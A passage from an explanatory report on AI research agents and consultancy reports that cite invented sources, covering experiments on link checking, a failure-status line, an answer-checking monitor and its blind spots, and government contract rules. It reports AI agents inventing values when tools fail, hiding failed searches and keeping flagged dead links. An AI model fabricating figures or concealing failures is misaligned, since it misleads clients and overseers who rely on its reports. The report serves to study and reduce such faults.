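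However, some accidental errors may be harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues chose conclusions that authoritative sources could disprove, so an agent that kept searching had a chance of finding the truth. No published figure exists for the 2025 sales of Belgian organ builders, so an agent would find nothing to contradict an invented one. If a consultancy published a made-up number and three trade sites copied it, an agent would find the same figure on four pages and might mistake this for independent confirmation.

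The share of reports affected depends on how often agents encounter invented claims and how often they accept them. If an agent found a persuasive false document in 2% of its tasks and accepted it half the time, 1% of its reports would contain the error. The 2% is only an illustration. The researchers planted the false documents themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would otherwise encounter them.

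### Can a nonexistent publication gather citations?

The McKinsey report already has at least two citations, one from Financial IT and one from EY. Its title also appears in news stories about the error. An agent that reads only a few lines of a search result could miss the word "fabricated" and take such a story as evidence that the report exists.

Invented references can also spread through academic papers. A researcher who copies one from an affected NeurIPS paper without checking the source gives the nonexistent work another citation. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so an invented title can appear in its results, and a quick search would then seem to confirm that the work exists.

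The NeurIPS findings and the estimates for biomedical journals cover only the first step, in which a false reference enters a published paper. Neither counts how many papers cite the same nonexistent work, so they cannot show how common such copying is. A researcher could measure it by taking references confirmed as false, such as the two thirds of Ansari's sample that were entirely invented, and searching for their titles in later papers and catalogues. The dates would show which paper cited each title first, but a later author might have got the title from the same model instead of copying it.

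## What reduces fabrication, and what have the buyers of reports changed?

Researchers have tested remedies for links to pages that do not exist, answers that do not disclose a failed search, figures that no tool returned, and sources that do not support the claims they are cited for. A remedy for one of these faults often does not fix the others. Governments have also changed their contracts with consultants.

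### Checking that links open

Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can call to test the links in its answer. The program requests each address and labels the link live if the page opens. If the site returns a "not found" error, the program uses the Wayback Machine to separate stale links from probably invented ones. Timeouts, paywalls and blocked visits count as unknown.

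Three models used the program on 435 questions. They could replace bad links and test again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about four rounds. The researchers also opened 600 links labelled unknown in a real browser, and 11% were dead. The last column of the table below uses that share to estimate how many dead links remained.

| Model | Broken links without the program | Broken links with it | Unknown | Estimated broken links, including unknown ones |
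|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |

The answers written without the program probably had unknown links too, so the improvement is still large, though its exact size is less certain. Elsewhere, the paper classes 2.4% of the links that GPT-5.1 proposed when using the program as stale or probably invented. That figure may include links the model later dropped. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure is 0.5%, lower than the 0.8% in its final answers.

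Weaker models may benefit less. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, called the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds. In the model's final answers, 7.5% of the links still did not work.

The experiment did not test whether the new links supported the claims. A model told that its link is broken can look for the right page, or it can cite any working page on the subject. Rao and colleagues also did not test letting agents cite only pages they have visited.

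Checking references without a link requires searching catalogues instead. According to Rao and colleagues, the checker developed with *CiteAudit* correctly judged 97% of generated test references but only 90% of real ones.

### Giving the model a way to admit failure

In an experiment by Sethi and colleagues, where every tool call returned something unusable, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers in 97 of 688 cases (14.10%). The researchers then instructed the model to write one line before each answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or, if the tool had not returned a usable value, "retrieval_status: FAILED". Dishonest answers fell to 6 of 688 (0.87%). Ninety-two answers changed from dishonest to honest, and one changed from honest to dishonest.

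Two other instructions told the model to verify the tool's output but gave it no way to report failure. They reduced dishonest answers only to 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a permitted alternative to answering. The original instructions told it to base its answer on the tool's value and did not cover what to do when there was none, so an invented balance at least looked like the requested answer.

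Word order may also matter. A model generates each word based on what it has already written, so it is unlikely to invent a balance after writing "FAILED". The line also makes the model check the tool's output before answering.

Some of the improvement may also have come from telling the model what to look for. The successful instruction lists signs of failure, such as empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which closely match the faults in the test. The paper does not report what happened with the list alone.

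The instruction also worked with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, though less well. Dishonest answers fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. Simple software can also check the status line to detect problems. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of the answer was honest more than 99% of the time, but almost half of the answers without the line contained fabrications.

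The tool failed every time in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the instruction does harm when the tool works. A model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. If 5% of an agent's tool calls fail, and the instruction prevents dishonest answers in 13.23% of those, as it did in the test, it prevents about 0.66 dishonest answers per 100 calls. If it also made the model reject just 0.7% of the good results, it would lose about as many correct answers as it prevented dishonest ones. The instruction might still be worth using, since a needless "not found" does less damage in a report than an invented figure, but a developer would have to measure how often it makes the model reject good results.

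The closest evidence on harm comes from Kaynar and colleagues, who told their agents to say when data was unavailable and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, while correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 44.9%. Those runs also all had a planted fault, but the agents had a second way to reach the answer, so excessive caution would have reduced the number of correct answers.

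This instruction helped most when the tool returned an error. When the system refused permission to open a file, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. When the tool returned only partial data, the instruction did not help, and fabrication went from 38% to 40%. An agent can follow an instruction to be honest and still fabricate if it has not detected the missing rows. The status line would probably have the same weakness, because the agent would write "OK" without having detected the gap.

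### Matching figures against what the tools returned

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that inspects an agent's final answer and can send it back once for revision. It makes up to four checks:

1. **Is the figure in the data?** Software picks out the main values in the answer and searches for them in everything the tools returned. If it finds none of them, it rejects the answer.
2. **Is there a figure to check?** If the answer contains no checkable value, the agent has to restate its result.
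3. **Is the calculation right?** For a sum, average or count, software repeats the calculation from the retrieved rows. This happens before the first check can reject anything, because a correct total often appears nowhere in the data.
4. **Does it answer the question?** A language model checks only whether the agent has switched to a different question.

An early version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model had no way to verify the answers, so the researchers moved most of the checking to ordinary code.

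| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without the fourth check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure or no result | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

These checks account for only part of the improvement. The monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents used, and it also advised the agent on what to try next after an error. That advice probably explains many of the additional correct answers, especially for the two Llama agents, whose success rates rose by about 20 percentage points. The agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor but also gave fewer correct answers. The supervision took a lot of extra computation, averaging 6.4 additional model calls per run.

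When the data was partial, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor was never triggered because there was no error message. Even if the checks had run, they would not have helped much. The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue had added up its rows correctly, so software recalculating the sum from those rows would have got the same number.

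A research report is harder to check than a database answer. A database column called "repair_sales_2022" fixes what its numbers mean. A web page may give the same amount as "€14m", "14 miljoen euro" or "fourteen million", with the year in a heading and the scope in a footnote. Software that searches for digits will miss some correct figures and accept others that mean something else. If a report gave €14 million as the value of organ repairs alone, the number would match the trade association's page, even though the figure there includes new organs. EY's claim that loyalty fraud had risen 89% since 2019 would also pass, because Forter did publish the 89% figure, but for an earlier period.

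An agent that reads a hundred pages also collects so many numbers that an invented one may match by accident. Suppose the pages contain 200 percentages, spread evenly and at random over the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The chance that a particular invented percentage appears among them is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The monitor's first check is even more lenient, as it rejects an answer only if *none* of its main values appear in the data. That is reasonable for a short answer with one or two numbers, but a report with nine invented figures and one real one would pass. Software for reports would therefore have to check each figure against the page cited for it. Even then, it could not check a claim without figures, such as KPMG's about AI agents at UBS.

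### Checking each claim against its source

A person or a program has to read the cited passage to catch an unsupported citation. Rasheed and colleagues want agents to store the passage behind each claim, check during writing that it supports the claim, and block claims that fail the check. They propose measuring the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source, the share of citations whose source supports the claim, and the average time an expert needs to verify a claim, in minutes. They report no measured times.

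Models can do some of this reading. Rao and colleagues cite a system, SemanticCite, that was 84% accurate at classifying whether sources supported claims. Suppose it checks a report with 40 citations, eight of them unsupported, and is equally accurate on supported and unsupported ones. It would flag about seven of the eight unsupported citations and five of the 32 supported ones. A person would then have about 12 passages to read instead of 40, but would probably miss one unsupported citation. Missing one may be acceptable in a marketing report, but not in a review of whether a welfare system is lawful.

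A checking model should also look beyond the material the writer used, which the second agent in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could not do.

Nobody seems to have timed a full human check of such a report, so the estimate below rests on assumptions. The assumed report has 40 citations, each attached to one claim. Twenty-five of the sources are short web pages or articles, ten are long documents, and five are behind a paywall, offline or in a foreign language. Eight of the citations do not support their claims, which is close to the rate that Li and colleagues measured for OpenAI's agent in 2025.

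| Task | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the reference and compare every detail | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Find and read the passage in a short source | 25 | 6 | 150 |
| Find and read the passage in a long source | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Obtain and read a difficult source | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Find a better source or rewrite the claim | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Total | | | 690 |

The total is 11.5 hours. It would range from just under six hours if every step took half as long to 23 hours if every step took twice as long. The check in the first row takes only 80 minutes and would expose most nonexistent references, so a firm that publishes a report citing a nonexistent book has skipped even this short step.

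The cost is small for a consultancy. At an assumed A$300 an hour, 11.5 hours would cost A$3,450, less than 1% of what the Australian government reportedly paid for Deloitte's welfare review. Deloitte's report had many more footnotes, but five times the work would still cost about 4% of the fee.

The time needed for checking is harder to accept for someone who uses a deep research agent to save time. Li and colleagues tested reports from OpenAI's agent that averaged 88 cited statements, which would take about 25 hours to check at the same pace. The agent writes such a report in tens of minutes. Rasheed and colleagues argue that an agent is only useful for research if checking its work takes much less effort than producing it, and by this estimate many reports would fail that test. A reader who needs to rely on only three or four of the claims would save more time.

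### What the Australian government changed

Some of Australia's rules predate the scandal. The government published optional contract clauses on AI on 17 March 2025, three and a half months before the date on Deloitte's Final Report. *Legal update no. 327* (2025), from the government's legal service, AGS, says the clauses require suppliers to get approval before using AI, check the accuracy of its output and keep detailed records. It gives the example of a consultant who uses AI to prepare reports. But the employment department had hired Deloitte in December 2024, before the clauses existed.

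The government later decided to go further by requiring firms on two government-wide supplier panels, one of which covers management consultancy, to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. The Digital Transformation Agency announced this requirement in *Trust*, a chapter of its plan for AI in the public service. The agency's *Appendix A* set a deadline of the end of 2025 for the panels and early 2026 for the wider set of government contracts.

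The main change for consultancies is a section on AI in the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), a template for orders from the consultancy panel. An agency can forbid any use of AI. If it allows AI, the order must name each system and state its purpose, how much it will be used, what government data it will receive and what safeguards will apply. The supplier remains fully responsible for the work and must check that AI output is accurate and reliable, keep detailed records and hand them over on request.

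Under these terms, Deloitte would have had to list ChatGPT and MyAssist, perhaps with "completing citations" as their purpose. An official who read that might have asked who would check the citations. Using the tools without listing them would have breached the contract as well as company policy.

The requirement to check output is weaker than it looks because it does not specify a method, such as opening every source, or require the supplier to record who checked what. Deloitte could have claimed to have met it, since it told the Department of Finance that its staff had reviewed the AI output. The duty to keep records covers the data that an AI system processes, which should include a list of sources that staff paste into a chatbot. It is less clear whether the duty covers the chatbot's answers.

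The AI section also has no refund term, and its only right to end the contract concerns banned systems, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. An agency that received a report full of invented sources would have to rely on the contract's general terms. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) recommends linking payments to milestones, so an agency could hold back the last instalment until the references have passed a check. Deloitte agreed to repay a final instalment, but only after journalists had exposed the errors.

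*Schedule 6* says agencies do not have to use the template, although the user guide says they should. The guide also warns that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. It does not mention the time it takes to check AI output, so an agency that follows it may underestimate the cost of allowing AI.

The employment department (DEWR) has its own, stricter rule. Organisations that deliver services for DEWR must not use AI to do so unless the department approves an application. DEWR's *Third-Party AI Assessment Framework* applies to every organisation with a contract to deliver services, but exempts internal business uses that are fully isolated from that work. The exemption would probably not cover using AI to tidy the footnotes of a report for the department.

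Broad rules of this kind can be difficult to follow. The law firm Mallesons points out in *The DTA's model AI clauses* that the optional clauses of March 2025 require consent even if a consultant uses AI only for background research. It advises agencies to think about how the clauses will work in practice instead of "copying them into their service contracts and hoping for the best". If suppliers have to declare every spell checker and search engine, officials may stop reading the declarations.

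The Department of Finance also tells its own employees, in guidance, to disclose AI use when it significantly influences policy, advice or operations, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*.

The best evidence in the Deloitte case came from an older rule unrelated to AI. According to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), standard contracts have required suppliers since May 2023 to report events that could damage the government's reputation. Deloitte sent its letter about ChatGPT and MyAssist to officials who were deciding whether the false references were such an event. Without that letter, the public would probably still assume that the disclosed code-analysis tools had invented the books.

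*Integrity in Procurement* also describes a tougher sanction. In August 2024 the department suspended the research company McNair from the consultancy panel over incidents that an outside investigator attributed to one employee. It lifted the suspension a year later, after McNair improved its data validation and introduced spot checks by supervisors. This is better than a refund in one respect, because the supplier has to change how it works before it can return.

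### What other governments changed

The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* (2025) also predates the scandals. It took effect on 24 February 2025 and states that it does not change policy, so it was not a response to these cases.

In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, released a draft contract clause on AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause is meant for contracts that buy AI capabilities, not consultancy reports. The law firm Jenner & Block warned in *AI for GSA Contractors* that contractors who merely use AI in their work should prepare for it too. But the provisions the firm lists concern how suppliers use data, what they document, and whether their systems are biased or ideologically neutral, not whether the sources in a report exist. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays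 Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported later that month that GSA had put the clause off to a later round of contract changes and extended the comment period.

Newfoundland and Labrador's guidelines for officials and South Africa's expert panel were more direct responses to each government's own case.

### Is human review enough?

The firms' public position is that people check what AI produces, as KPMG's guidelines and Deloitte Australia's policy require.

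A person who opens each source will notice that a book does not exist, and will usually notice that a 2019 press release does not mention AI. Software can also detect nonexistent books, but it is less reliable at checking what a source says. The Australian officials who checked Deloitte's footnotes found problems that the newspaper had not raised, so careful human review works better than none.

But the firms' rules did not ensure that anyone carried out such a review, or did it well. Deloitte gave conflicting accounts of its own review. Either staff followed the policy and it was too weak to catch a nonexistent book cited six times, or they ignored it and the firm's procedures did not detect this before a newspaper called.

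KPMG's rule on checking sources did not prevent the errors in *Total Experience* either. A reviewer who had opened the link about JR East would have seen the problem within a minute or two. "Human review" probably meant reading the text for sense and style, which is how most people review a colleague's draft, and that kind of reading often misses fabricated references.

Even a proper check of sources can fail, as it did when an Australian official approved the wrong law journal. Reviewers also get tired and may check the fortieth footnote less carefully than the first.

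A client can't assess a promise of human review without some record of it. If a report came with a table listing each citation's supporting passage, the name of the person who read it and the date, the client could check five random entries in less than an hour. A reviewer would also have trouble completing the entry for a book that does not exist. None of the contract terms described above requires such a table.

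In September, Deloitte issued a disclaimer about the academic literature. A disclaimer like that would fit poorly with the new order template, which makes suppliers fully responsible for their work.

Law firms have started to use the case in advice to clients. HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) presents it as a reason to reconsider who is liable when a supplier uses AI. In the accounting press, Gaetano wrote in *False info, real problems* (September 2026) that even the world's largest accounting firms had not brought hallucinations under control.

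### Has any of this been shown to work?

In controlled tests, the link checker, the status line and the monitor each reduced the faults they were designed to reduce. Nobody seems to have tested them together in a commercial deep research agent, or counted invented sources in consultancy reports before and after a firm adopted them.

There is no comparable evidence that the contract and disclosure rules reduce fabrication. The Australian government has tabled three reports on large consultancy contracts, and none records a breach of the government's code of conduct for suppliers. This is weak evidence about false references, because the reports cover only contracts worth at least A$2 million. They exclude work like Deloitte's welfare review, which cost less than a quarter of that.

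A proper evaluation would compare how often invented sources appear in random samples of reports from before and after the template changed. If 10% of reports contained an invented source before the change and 5% did afterwards, researchers would have to check about 435 reports from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Looking up the references in those 870 reports would take about 1,160 hours, at 40 references per report and two minutes per reference. Software could do much of that work, but agencies would first have to release the many reports they keep private.
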